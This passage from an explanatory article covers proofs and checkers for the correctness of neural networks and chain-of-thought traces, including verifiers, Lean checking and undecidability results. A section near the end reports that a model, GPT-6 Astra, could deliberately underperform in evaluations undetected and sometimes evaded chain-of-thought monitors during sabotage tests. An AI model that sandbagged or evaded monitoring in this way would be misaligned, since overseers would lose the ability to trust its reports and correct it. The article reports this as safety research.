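- **Initiation:** before the first column, both sides are zero.
- **Preservation:** one more column changes the left side by $10^k(r_k + 10c_{k+1} - c_k)$. By the column rule, this equals $10^k(a_k + b_k)$, which is what the two new digits add to the right side. The new carry is again 0 or 1, because a column sum is at most 9 + 9 + 1 = 19.
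- **Sufficiency:** after $n$ columns, $A_n$ and $B_n$ are the whole numbers, so the digits with the last carry in front of them are the sum.
- **Termination:** the number of columns left, $n - k$, falls by one each time.

This proof about the school method covers numbers of any length, but it applies to a language model only if the model follows that method.

Another difficulty is that the addition loop advances one column at a time, whereas the model writes one token per pass and may need several for each column. The proof can require the invariant to hold only at the ends of lines and treat all the passes that write one line as a single step. It must then also show that every line ends, so the termination measure must count the columns left and, within a column, the tokens left in the line.

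### Finding the right column

The column rule has $10 \cdot 10 \cdot 2 = 200$ cases. If the network received only two digits and a carry, running it on all 200 cases would prove preservation. But the network receives the whole text. There are about $10^{40}$ problems with two 20-digit numbers, and the model has to process 20 columns in each.

Preservation therefore requires the network to find the right three symbols and combine them correctly. Finding them gets harder as the text grows, while combining them does not. To process column 57, the network has to identify which column it has reached and find the matching digit in each number and the last carry it wrote, among hundreds of similar digits.

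A transformer searches its text with attention. An attention layer gives every token a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, where a token with score $s$ gets a weight proportional to $e^s$. If the right token's score exceeds every other score by at least $g$ in a text of $N$ tokens, its weight is at least

$$\frac{e^g}{e^g + N - 1}$$

This is the exact weight when all the other scores are equal and lie $g$ below. For a gap of 10, the weight falls as the text grows:

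| Tokens in the text | Weight on the right token, gap of 10 | Gap needed for a weight of 0.96 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 10.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.69 | 12.4 |
| 100,000 | 0.18 | 14.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 17.0 |

This effect is called attention dilution. A weight of 0.18 still leads to the right answer if the remaining 0.82 is spread evenly over the ten digits, because the right digit then receives the most weight. But a proof has to cover every allowed prompt, including one in which almost all the other digits are 3.

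Suppose the later layers pick the digit with the most total weight. A weight above one half on the right token is then enough to pick the right digit, and a gap of 10 guarantees this weight for up to 22,027 tokens. Proving that the gap never falls below 10 would therefore establish this part of the preservation proof up to that length. For this part to hold at any length, the gap would have to grow by about 2.3 every time the text becomes ten times longer. A network with fixed weights usually can't do this, because it normalises its vectors to a limited size, which also limits the scores.

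### Theorems about training

Some theorems show that training produces networks that carry out procedures step by step. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves one that deals directly with dilution. The task resembles a chain of carries. The prompt lists links between variables, and the model writes out the values one at a time. For example, suppose values run from 0 to 5 and wrap around. Given B = A + 2, C = B + 5 and A = 3, the model should write B = 5 and then C = 4.

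Huang and colleagues study a transformer with a single layer and no information about positions. It is trained first on one-link problems, where the feed-forward part learns to apply an operation, and then on two-link problems, where attention learns to find the relevant link. They prove that the trained model also works on much longer chains, of up to roughly $d^{c}$ links, where $d$ is the vocabulary size and $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1. This is because at most about $d^{-c}$ of the trained model's attention goes to irrelevant text, so the amount of irrelevant text can grow by a factor of about $d^{c}$ before it outweighs the relevant part.

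The result is weaker when the operations are arbitrary permutations of the values. Of the 120 permutations of five values, 24 send the first value to the third. A model that attends to the wrong link therefore often writes the right value, which weakens the training signal to correct its attention. Huang and colleagues prove only that the model can handle chains twice as long as those it trained on. The model can then label longer problems with its own answers, train on them and double the length again. After enough rounds, it reaches the longest chain that the number of available variable names allows. In their experiments, small transformers showed the same difference between the two kinds of operation, and self-training improved the results for arbitrary permutations.

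The theorem depends on strong assumptions:

- The vocabulary grows without limit, and the theorem does not specify how large it has to be.
- Training may change only two of the 25 blocks of the matrix that determines attention. The others stay at zero.
- The model's output scores have a fixed ceiling for each vocabulary size.
- No variable name is used for two different variables in a chain, so attention can find the next link by matching names. Digits in a number have no names, so addition would need a label for each column.

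The guarantee also holds only on average. Huang and colleagues measure accuracy over random problems and, at each step, assume that all earlier lines are correct. If the average error per step is $\epsilon$, the chance of any mistake in a random chain of $L$ steps is at most $L\epsilon$. But a contract has to hold for every allowed prompt, and a model with an average error of one in a million can still always fail on particular problems.

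*Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis, 2025) obtains a guarantee for every input with a very different network. The network has two layers, no attention, and a memory of fixed size in which every binary digit has its own place. It repeatedly reads the whole memory and computes the next contents, and software rounds each output to 0 or 1.

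For addition, the network learns a method that handles all columns at once. Each round replaces the first number with the column sums, ignoring carries, and the second with the carries moved one place to the left. In binary, 3 and 1 are 11 and 01. One round turns these into 10 and 10, and the next into 000 and 100, which add up to 4. Each round preserves the total, so the total is an inductive invariant. After $k$ rounds, the last $k$ digits of the carries are zero, so the process ends.

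The training examples are the rules for single columns. For two 10-bit numbers there are 40 examples, compared with about a million possible pairs. For a digit that should be 1, the matching rule pushes the network's average output up, and other rules that would also set that digit push it down slightly. Back de Luca and colleagues prove that addition tolerates up to three such conflicts and that at most one occurs. A single trained network's output varies randomly around this average, so they average the outputs of many networks. The number of networks needed grows with the square of the number of digits. With high probability, the averaged output is then right for every input and every round.

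This proof assumes infinitely wide layers. Back de Luca and colleagues also trained real networks with 50,000 hidden neurons each, but only on the simpler task of rearranging digits. Every column has its own inputs, so the network never has to search for the right column, but it also can't handle a longer number without retraining.

Both papers prove what a training method produces under idealised conditions. Expressiveness theorems prove only that suitable weights exist, for example by compiling a C-RASP program into a transformer. Neither kind of theorem establishes whether a particular trained model meets its contract.

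### A proof about given weights

*Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) comes closest to a completed induction proof for the weights of an existing language model. It shows that Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, can simulate a lag system, which rewrites a string of symbols. At each step, a lag system reads the first two symbols, appends whatever its rule for that pair prescribes, and deletes the first symbol. For example, if the rule for AB is "append C", the string ABD becomes BDC.

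The lag system has 249 symbols and 1,857 rules, which is enough to simulate any computer program. All but 14 of the rules append one symbol. The other 14 append two, and only these make the string longer.

The proof has the same structure as the one for addition. The invariant is that after $k$ steps, the string built from the model's outputs encodes the lag system's string. It holds at the start because the software encodes the input. To prove that each step preserves it, Lewandowski and colleagues ran the model on all 1,857 pairs that have a rule, and it gave the right output each time. By induction, the simulation is correct for strings of any length and any number of steps. The proof has no termination measure, and none could exist for all inputs, because some programs the system imitates run forever.

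The check was possible because the model never receives the whole string. At each step, ordinary software cuts out the first two symbols, places them after a fixed prompt that lists all the rules, and appends the model's output to the end of the string. The model has to find the right rule in the prompt, but the prompt never gets longer, so dilution can't increase. Since there are only 1,857 possible inputs, one can test them all.

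The same method could prove column addition correct. Software would pass the model two digits and a carry, and someone would check all 200 possible inputs. The result would hold for numbers of any length, but ordinary code would find the columns and run the loop, leaving the model to act as a 200-row lookup table. A model that writes its reasoning into one growing text has to find the columns and keep track of the loop itself.

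Lewandowski and colleagues found their prompt by automated trial and error, using feedback about which rules the model still got wrong. They proved nothing about other prompts. They also showed that networks with random, untrained weights can simulate the same lag system if one trains a code that translates the system's symbols into the network's inputs and outputs. This worked for all 30 random initialisations of each of three network designs with vectors of 64 numbers. So a model's ability to simulate any program is little evidence of how it responds to ordinary prompts.

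The check of the 1,857 cases is a test run, so it supports the induction only if the model always gives the same output for the same input. Lewandowski and colleagues therefore always chose the highest-scoring token and fixed all random seeds. Other people also need access to the model to repeat the run. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) reported a similar result for gemini-1.5-pro-001 with 2,027 rules. A later version of the proof used Gemini-1.5-Pro-002, but that model is no longer available, so nobody can check the result again. This is why the 2026 paper uses an open-weight model.

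As of October 2026, there seems to be no published proof that a trained language model using chain of thought meets a contract for prompts of every length. Jiang and colleagues verify C-RASP programs, not trained weights, and leave chain of thought to future work.

### When the model samples its tokens

If the model draws its tokens at random, any step may break the invariant. If the probability of this is at most $\delta$ at every step and the run takes at most $T$ steps, the probability that the invariant ever breaks is at most $T\delta$. With $\delta = 0.0001$ and $T = 1{,}000$, this bound is 0.1. The errors don't have to be independent, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities.

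Barthe and colleagues (2016), in *A program logic for union bounds*, built this rule into Hoare logic. Each triple $\{P\}\,S\,\{Q\}$ carries a number $\beta$, an upper limit on the probability that $Q$ fails when $S$ starts in a state that satisfies $P$. When two programs run in sequence, their limits add. If a loop's body has limit $\beta$ and runs at most $k$ times, the loop's limit is $k\beta$. *Trace Abstraction Modulo Probability* (2018) explains that $k$ comes from a termination measure, a whole-number quantity whose starting value limits the number of repetitions. The measure therefore also limits the total probability of error.

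The limit $\beta$ has to hold for every state that satisfies the precondition, as the definition in *An Assertion-Based Program Logic for Probabilistic Programs* (2018) states. For a language model, this means every text that the procedure can reach and that satisfies the invariant, so a low average error is not enough. Suppose a model adds correctly except after 20 carries in a row, when it always makes a mistake. In random problems this affects fewer than one column in 100,000, so the error rate estimated from tests would be far below 0.0001. But the model fails every time it adds 1 to a number made of 30 nines.

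The limit of 0.0001 also requires the network to score the correct token far above the others. The formula for attention weights applies to token choice too, with vocabulary size in place of text length. If exactly one token is correct and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, a score gap of 10 guarantees the correct token a probability of only 0.18. To guarantee 0.9999, the gap has to be about 20.7. A procedure that always takes the highest-scoring token needs only a gap above zero.

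Even then, the guarantee weakens as the run gets longer, because the error limits for each step add up. If each step's error probability is at most 0.0001, the limit for 10,000 steps is 1, which proves nothing. A fixed limit per step can therefore support a guarantee only for runs of bounded length.

One can also examine a model's possible responses directly, without invariants. For a single prompt, BEAVER (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes guaranteed bounds on the probability that a response satisfies a given property. The tool builds a tree of possible responses, always continuing with the most probable text it hasn't settled. If that text is unfinished, the tool runs the model once and adds every possible next token to the tree. If it is complete, a separate program accepts or rejects it. If the accepted responses so far have a total probability of 0.90 and the rejected ones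 0.04, the true probability of an acceptable response lies between 0.90 and 0.96.

Wadhwa and colleagues used BEAVER to check five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters for leaks of private information, insecure code and toxic text. They count a prompt as risky if the probability of an acceptable response is below a chosen threshold. With BEAVER, they proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts risky as with a method based on sampling responses. The proofs cover real weights and random token choice, but each one applies to a single prompt. To generalize to many prompts, they draw a random sample and verify each prompt in it. For every model and task, they conclude with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the adversarial contexts they sampled from are risky.

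Long chains of thought are difficult for this approach because there are so many ways to word them. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.99 at every step, no text of 1,000 tokens has a probability above about 0.00004. BEAVER would then have to accept more than 11,000 complete texts to prove that an acceptable response has a probability of at least one half. For reasoning models, Wadhwa and colleagues instead sample the chain of thought and compute limits only for the answer that follows it.

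## What does checking a written reasoning trace establish?

A proof about a chain-of-thought procedure has to cover every text the procedure could produce. It is much easier to check one reasoning trace, the text a model has already written for one prompt. For 478 + 256, a checker reads three lines and adds two digits and a carry in each. If all three lines are right, the answer, 734, is right too. The checker doesn't use the network's weights, so the size of the network doesn't matter. But the check covers only this sum, and the same model could still get 479 + 256 wrong.

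Column addition has a fixed layout that a short program can read. But most traces are written in ordinary prose and must be translated into formal logic before a solver can check them.

### From sentences to formulas

A step-wise checker works through a trace one sentence at a time. A language model translates each sentence into a formula, a process called autoformalization. The checker also collects the premises the formula depends on, which may come from the question, a source document or common sense. A solver or proof assistant then determines whether the formula follows from those premises.

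Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, use the SMT solver Z3. Let $K$ be everything the checker has accepted so far and $F$ the formula for the new step. The query has the same form as the one for a network's contract:

$$K \wedge \neg F$$

If $K \wedge \neg F$ is unsatisfiable, the step follows from $K$. If $K \wedge F$ is unsatisfiable, the step contradicts $K$. If both are satisfiable, the checker prompts a language model for additional premises that would make the step follow. A step without adequate premises counts as ungrounded, and a step that the model can't express in the solver's language counts as untranslatable.

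Here is a trace adapted from the paper's own example. The question states that Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, and asks whether he qualifies for benefits in 2023. A document states that a child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies. The model writes:

1. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob.
2. He is therefore at most 15 years old in 2023.
3. He is under 21 and lives with a parent, so he qualifies.

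| Step | Formula, in short | Premise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | born in 2005; lives with Bob; Bob is a parent | the question | follows |
| 2 | age in 2023 ≤ 15 | age ≤ year − birth year | ungrounded |
| 3 | Charlie qualifies | the rule in the document | follows |

The premise for step 2 implies that Charlie is at most 18. The solver can then set his age to 17, which fits everything in $K$ but violates the step, so the step doesn't follow from $K$. It doesn't contradict $K$ either, because an age of 10 would satisfy both. Feng and colleagues call a step like this a contradiction, but it is one only with the added premise that a person's age is at least the year minus the birth year minus one, which would make Charlie 17 or 18. The verdict therefore depends on which premises the language model supplies.

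Step 3 passes because an age of at most 18 is under 21. The trace is invalid even though its answer is right, so checking the answer alone would not reveal the error.

### How much do checkers accept?

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on logic puzzles (ProofWriter), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and tax law (SARA). The last column below follows from their other figures:

| Dataset | Traces accepted | Right answers, all traces | Right answers, accepted traces | Right answers, rejected traces |
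|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 75.8% | 94.1% | 61% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 81.4% | 84.3% | 80% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 80.0% | 87.0% | 79% |

The checker's acceptance of a trace is a useful sign that the answer is right on the logic puzzles, but it hardly separates right answers from wrong ones on the biomedical questions. In all three datasets, most rejected traces had reached the right answer. The experiment scores only final answers, so it doesn't show how many faulty steps the checker found or missed.

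Most rejections were for ungrounded steps. When Feng and colleagues switched off the search for premises, the checker accepted at most 3.3% of the traces in any dataset, so almost every trace relies on something the model didn't write down. When they gave the model the checker's feedback and let it revise, the acceptance rate on ProofWriter rose from 45.2% to 60.1%, but the share of right answers fell slightly, from 75.8% to 74.1%.

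*Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) checks mathematical solutions with the proof assistant Lean 4. Lean is a language for writing theorems and proofs, and a small trusted program called the kernel checks every proof. GPT-4o turns each step of a solution into a Lean theorem whose assumptions come from the question and earlier steps. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 then has up to 16 attempts to prove each theorem.

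Of 43,652 steps, 30,809 were translated into valid Lean statements (71%, although the paper reports 72.2%). The prover proved 25,017 of them, or 57% of all steps. A failed proof doesn't refute a step, because the translation may be wrong or the prover may have needed more attempts. A proved step is also weak evidence that the whole solution is correct: 56.7% of proved steps came from solutions with a correct final answer, compared with 40.4% of steps whose proofs failed.

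Liu and colleagues therefore use the results to help choose among five solutions, not as a proof of any of them. A small LSTM turns each solution's sequence of results into a score, which they combine with the score from a process reward model, a network trained to judge how promising each step is. On 500 competition problems, Llama 3.1 was right 49.1% of the time with a single solution. Choosing by the reward model alone raised this to 58.1%, and choosing by the combined score raised it to 60.0%.

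### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Z3 or Lean can check a formula very reliably once it exists, but no comparable method guarantees that the formula means the same thing as the sentence it translates. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that VeriCoT proves only that the translation follows from the inferred premises.

Their example contains a small slip of this kind. The last step is that Charlie qualifies in 2023, but the formula is just "Charlie qualifies". The missing year does no harm here. But if the model had concluded that Charlie qualifies in 2030, when he will be 24 or 25, and the translator had dropped the year again, the formula would be the same and the false step would pass.

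A translator can also repeat the model's mistake. In one of Liu and colleagues' problems, a shirt costs \$14.40 after a 60% discount, and the task is to find the original price. The Lean theorem assumes that 14.40 is 0.4 times the original price and concludes that it is \$36. Suppose the model treats "60% off" as "60% of the price" and answers \$24. If the translator also writes 0.6 instead of 0.4, Lean accepts the proof, because $0.6 \cdot 24 = 14.4$.

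Contradictory premises are another danger, since every statement follows from them. VeriCoT therefore discards any candidate premise that contradicts $K$. It can also use a language model to judge the premises, and this model rated 84% to 93% of the common-sense premises acceptable, depending on the dataset.

Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to compare each Lean translation with its original step, and it rated 5,733 of the 30,809 translations (18.6%) as poor matches. If the prover succeeded on those as often as on the rest, about 4,700 of its proofs concern the wrong statement. The true number could be higher or lower, and GPT-4o-mini also makes mistakes.

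*Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback* (2025) has the translating model call two tools, one that checks whether the Lean statement compiles and one that checks whether it matches the problem. The compilation check is exact, but the matching check is a judgement about meaning. *LeanPRM* (2026) pairs each line of a Lean proof with an explanation in ordinary mathematical language, which must not claim more than the line proves. It also keeps failed proofs as labelled examples of faulty reasoning. Matching the proof and explanation line by line leaves less room for their meanings to diverge, but comparing them still requires someone who understands both.

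### Learning a verifier from examples

A learned verifier can read the original sentences, so it needs no translation. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, calculate how many examples are enough to train one. Each example consists of a problem and a trace, labelled with the first faulty step if there is one. Suppose a finite set $H$ of candidate verifiers includes a perfect one. The learner may pick any candidate that makes no mistake on

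$$m = \frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(\ln |H| + \ln \frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, this candidate errs on at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of new traces from the same distribution. The reason is that a worse candidate survives all $m$ examples with probability at most $(1-\epsilon)^m$, and $H$ contains at most $|H|$ such candidates.

If 1,000 bits describe each candidate, guaranteeing an error of at most 1% with 99% confidence takes about 70,000 labelled traces. For a network with 7 billion 16-bit parameters, the formula gives nearly eight trillion. Far fewer traces may work in practice, but this theorem would not guarantee that error rate.

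The guarantee also fails if the model revises its trace in response to the verifier's feedback. If the verifier rejects the fourth step, the model will generate replacements until one passes. If each faulty attempt independently had a 1% chance of acceptance, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attempts passes. The real chance could be much higher, because the revised traces no longer come from the distribution that the verifier was trained on.

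Balcan and colleagues therefore define a stronger goal. On most problems, a trustable verifier must reject every faulty trace, however the model produced it. Training one requires a "gold standard" reasoner that supplies correct traces. If each problem has only a few correct traces and the learner receives all of them, $m$ problems are still enough. The learner creates faulty examples by replacing correct steps with every other possible step. This is practical when there are few alternatives, as with steps like "set variable 3 to true", but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{50}$ different ten-token steps. The verifier also rejects a valid argument if the gold standard reasoner would never produce it.

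When each problem has many correct traces and the learner sees one at random, it can accept only the traces that all the surviving candidates accept. This verifier never accepts a faulty trace, because the perfect candidate is always among the survivors. However, the number of training problems grows with $|H|$ instead of its logarithm, and Balcan and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable in general. For candidates of 1,000 bits, that means more than $10^{300}$ problems.

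### Models that prove their answers

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train the model, but a person writes the verifier $V$ for one task. The model gives an answer, $V$ asks it questions over one or more rounds, and $V$ accepts or rejects the answer. The person proves two things about $V$. For every input, some prover can convince $V$ of the right answer (completeness). For every input and every wrong answer, no prover can convince $V$ with probability above a small number $s$ (soundness). This probability is taken only over $V$'s random choice of questions, so soundness doesn't depend on which inputs are common.

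Amit and colleagues trained a transformer to compute greatest common divisors and prove them. A standard proof for this task needs just two extra numbers. To show that the greatest common divisor of 240 and 46 is 2, the model supplies −9 and 47:

$$-9 \cdot 240 + 47 \cdot 46 = 2$$

The verifier checks this equation and checks that 2 divides both numbers. Any common divisor also divides the left side, which equals 2, so it can't exceed 2. A wrong answer has no such proof, so $s$ is zero.

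The model is guaranteed to be correct only on average. If $V$ accepts its answers with probability $\beta$ on random inputs, at least a fraction $\beta - s$ of its answers are right. Papernotes' summary of *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* gives an acceptance rate of 96% for the best version of the divisor model. The verifier rejects every wrong answer from this model, whereas a test accuracy of 96% wouldn't show which answers are wrong.

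Software can withhold each answer until $V$ accepts it. The combined system then meets the contract "every released answer is correct" for all inputs, except with probability $s$, and this requires no proof about the weights. The contract guarantees only partial correctness, so a system that releases nothing because $V$ never accepts an answer also satisfies it. Retrying is also much safer than with a learned verifier. If $s$ is one in a million, the chance of releasing a wrong answer over 100 attempts with fresh random questions is at most one in 10,000, even if the model adapts after every rejection.

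The method requires a task whose right answer is precisely defined. In principle, interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, but the prover may need an impractical amount of computation. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) pursues "doubly-efficient" interactive proofs, which limit the work of both the honest prover and the verifier.

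### Checking the answer instead of the trace

If a verifier can check the answer directly, the trace is not needed to establish correctness. A finished Sudoku grid is right or wrong however the model found it. The same is true of larger problems in mathematics when the model outputs a Lean proof, which Lean's kernel can check.

An internal version of GPT-6 Astra solved the ten long-standing problems in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026). According to the announcement that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model found the arguments, people prepared manuscripts with its help, and the model then formalized each argument in Lean. OpenAI separately released the model's narration of its thinking. Quartz (2026) reports that the manuscript has 249 pages and the Lean files contain no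 "sorry", the keyword that marks an unproved gap.

A reader can find out whether one of these theorems is true without the narration, which could be confused or even invented. The reader does have to trust Lean's kernel and confirm that the formal statement, with its definitions and any added axioms, expresses the original problem. Translation errors can still affect that statement, but not every step of the argument. During training, *JURY-RL* (2026) likewise translates the question and the proposed answer instead of the trace.

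Without a formal proof, readers have to judge a result by its written argument. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) presented attempts at ten research problems and noted that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

Even a perfect check of every published proof wouldn't show how reliable the model is. Willison (2026) points out that the August announcement didn't reveal how many problems the model had tried and failed to solve. A success rate would also only be an average, and the next prompt could still be one that the model always gets wrong.

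Legal and medical questions rarely have answers that a program can check, so people have more reason to examine the trace.

### Did the network reach its answer that way?

A valid trace shows that an argument for the answer exists, but the network may have found the answer differently. On 478 + 256, it might compute 734 from the prompt in a single pass and then write out the column additions without using them. A network that relies on each carry could write the same lines, so checking the text alone cannot distinguish the two. One could instead change a carry in the text and see whether the later digits change.

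The difference matters when someone reads the trace as the reason for a decision. Suppose a bank allows either of two rules for judging a loan, and a model picks the stricter rule for women. Each trace could apply its rule correctly. Detecting the unfairness requires comparing two runs, so a checker that examines only one can't do it.

Recent evidence suggests that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what a model is doing. A 2025 paper, whose authors included several OpenAI researchers, called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo. OpenAI's *Safety overview* of GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September 2026, reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform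 in evaluations undetected, and it sometimes evaded the monitors during sabotage tasks.

These findings come mostly from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. In OpenAI's broader evaluations, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text, and suggests that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. It concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

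The tests measured whether a monitor detects misbehaviour, not whether each written step is logically valid. A step-by-step checker would be no better at detecting an omitted reason, because it can only reject steps that the model writes down.

Forkast, a trade publication, reports that Astra scored 60.9% on controlling its chain of thought, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra uses "recurrent depth", which OpenAI's overview doesn't mention. If Astra repeats layers, as looped transformers do, it can do more computation before each token without leaving a written record.

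## Can any algorithm settle these questions in general?

Most of the verifiers described so far sometimes return "unknown" or run out of time. Faster computers and tighter bounds would settle some of these cases. But for several kinds of network that run in steps, verification is provably undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every contract, however long it runs.

### Recurrent networks

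One of the simplest specifications requires that a network accept no input. A recurrent network with ReLU neurons can read words over a finite alphabet and accept a word if its final output is at least ½. Bollig proves that no algorithm can decide, for every such network, whether it accepts at least one word.

The proof uses probabilistic finite automata, which Michael Rabin introduced in 1963. Such an automaton moves between a few states at random, with probabilities that depend on the letter it reads. A word's score is the probability that the automaton ends in a final state.

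Bollig's main building block has two states, A and B. It starts in A, and B is final. When it reads 0, it stays in A if it is there, and returns from B to A with probability ½. When it reads 1, it moves from A to B with probability ½, and stays in B if it is there. If $p$ is the probability of being in B, reading 0 changes it to $p/2$ and reading 1 changes it to $p/2 + 1/2$. For the word 1101:

| Letter read | $p$ | $p$ in binary |
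|---|---|---|
| – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 0.375 | 0.011 |
| 1 | 0.6875 | 0.1011 |

The score is the word written backwards after the binary point. Different words that start with 1 always have different scores, so one number can store a word of any length. A single recurrent neuron computes the same score:

$$h_t = \text{ReLU}(0.5\,h_{t-1} + 0.5\,x_t)$$

This is the earlier neuron that keeps half its memory, with inputs of 0 and 0.5.

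Larger automata have a different table of probabilities for each letter, but the network has only one weight matrix. Bollig therefore copies each state once per letter, so that only one letter leads into each copy. Every neuron has a bias of −1, and the current letter adds 1 to its own copies, which cancels their bias. The other copies receive at most zero, which ReLU turns into zero. The network's state then holds the automaton's exact probabilities.

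The last part of the proof encodes a problem that Emil Post proved undecidable in 1946. Each symbol has an upper and a lower string of bits, and the question is whether some sequence of symbols gives the same string above and below. Suppose $a$ has 1 above and 11 below, and $b$ has 110 above and 10 below. The sequence $ab$ is a match, because both strings are 1110. For any set of symbols, one can build an automaton whose score $p_1$ encodes the upper string and another whose score $p_2$ encodes the lower string. They combine into a single automaton with the score

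$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(p_1 + 1 - p_2)$$

which equals ½ exactly when the strings match. For $ab$, both scores are 0.4375 and $s = 0.5$. For $a$ alone, they are 0.5 and 0.75, so $s = 0.375$. A further automaton computes $s(1-s)$, which reaches ¼ only at $s = ½$. The network that simulates it, with its threshold set accordingly, accepts a word exactly when Post's problem has a match. An algorithm that could tell whether any such network accepts a word would therefore solve Post's problem.

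The proof assumes exact arithmetic and words of unlimited length. If the hidden neurons could output only 0 or 1, a network with $n$ of them would have at most $2^n$ states, and the question would be decidable.

### What undecidability means for invariants

The theorem is about all such networks at once, so it doesn't prevent a proof about any particular one. If the contract is that a network accepts nothing, a program can show that a false contract is false by trying all words in order of length, because it will eventually find one the network accepts. If the contract is true, the program runs forever.

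It follows that some true contracts have no inductive invariant consisting of finitely many linear inequalities, so a tool that searches only for linear invariants must fail on them. Suppose that every network that accepts nothing had such an invariant. An algorithm can check any candidate, because one step of a ReLU network is piecewise linear. It could therefore alternate between trying the next word and checking the next candidate, and one of the two searches would always succeed. The algorithm would then decide whether a network accepts any word, which is impossible. The same argument applies to polynomial inequalities, because Alfred Tarski's algorithm can check those too.

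### Transformers and counting programs

*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) proves that the same question is undecidable for transformer encoders, in which each position can also attend to later positions. The proof uses a tiling problem, which asks whether tiles can be arranged in rows of one, two, three and so on, so that neighbouring tiles fit together and the arrangement starts and ends with given tiles. This tiling problem is undecidable because each row can represent one moment of a program's run.

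A word can list the tiles row by row. The transformer must compare each tile with the next one and with the tile in the same column of the next row, which is $k$ positions later if the current row has $k$ tiles. Sälzer and colleagues construct attention heads that find both positions, and the transformer accepts if every pair fits.

Their construction uses hardmax attention, which gives all its weight to the highest-scoring position and divides it equally if there is a tie. It also needs exact position numbers, but the question stays undecidable if the number of bits per value grows only with the logarithm of the word's length. Two restrictions make it decidable:

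- **A limit on length.** An algorithm can try every word up to the limit $n$. The problem is NP-complete if one measures running time against $n$, and NEXPTIME-complete if one measures it against the number of digits in $n$. NEXPTIME is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed "yes" answer in exponential time. Its hardest problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm.
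- **A fixed number of bits per value.** The transformer can then distinguish only so many situations. If it accepts a very long word, one can cut out part of the word without changing the output. When the position information also repeats periodically, the shortest accepted word is at most exponentially long in the size of the transformer.

Sälzer and colleagues left open whether their undecidability result also holds for softmax attention, the standard kind. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) helps answer this by proving that no algorithm can decide whether a program in C-RASP, the language of counting programs, accepts at least one word. The proof uses the fact that no algorithm can tell whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers (Hilbert's tenth problem). Since every C-RASP program compiles into a softmax transformer, the question is also undecidable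 for softmax transformers with exact arithmetic.

The same result explains why Huang and colleagues' theorem about length generalization doesn't specify how long the training words have to be. Suppose we could compute, from the size of two C-RASP programs, a length such that if they agree on all words up to that length, they agree on all words. We could then decide whether they are equivalent by running both on every word up to that length, but this problem is undecidable. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) notes that the required length must grow faster than any computable function of program size.

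Computable limits exist for C-RASP programs with one layer, and for some with two. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) also reports an exponential limit for the part of C-RASP corresponding to finite precision. Equivalence is therefore decidable for that part, although testing all words of exponential length would be infeasible.

### Chain of thought

A system is Turing-complete if, given enough time and memory, it can carry out any computation that a computer program can. No algorithm can tell for every program and input whether the program stops, so no algorithm can tell for every run of a Turing-complete system whether the run stops.

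Earlier proofs that chain-of-thought transformers are Turing-complete needed hardmax attention. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) gives a proof for softmax attention. The transformer in the proof simulates a counter machine, a program whose memory is a few whole numbers that it can raise, lower and compare with zero. The chain of thought records the machine's steps, and the transformer can work out the current numbers by counting those steps.

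The proof multiplies all attention scores by the logarithm of the text's length, so the gap between scores can grow fast enough to offset attention dilution. When the order of the letters matters, the transformer also needs information about relative positions. Without it, the counting version of the procedure can't even recognise palindromes.

The simulation is also extremely slow. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) note in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* that its length grows exponentially with the simulated machine's running time, and that the number of bits per value grows in proportion to that time. Their own construction rounds activations and attention weights, as real models do, and takes about as many steps as the simulated machine. But each network works only up to a chosen number of steps, and its depth and width grow with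 the logarithm of that number. They calculate that a standard 16-bit format is enough for texts of up to about $10^{38}$ tokens, whereas the same rounding can break earlier constructions on short texts even with 32 bits.

These are the assumptions behind each result:

| Model | Attention | Precision | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU recurrent network | none | exact | unlimited | undecidable |
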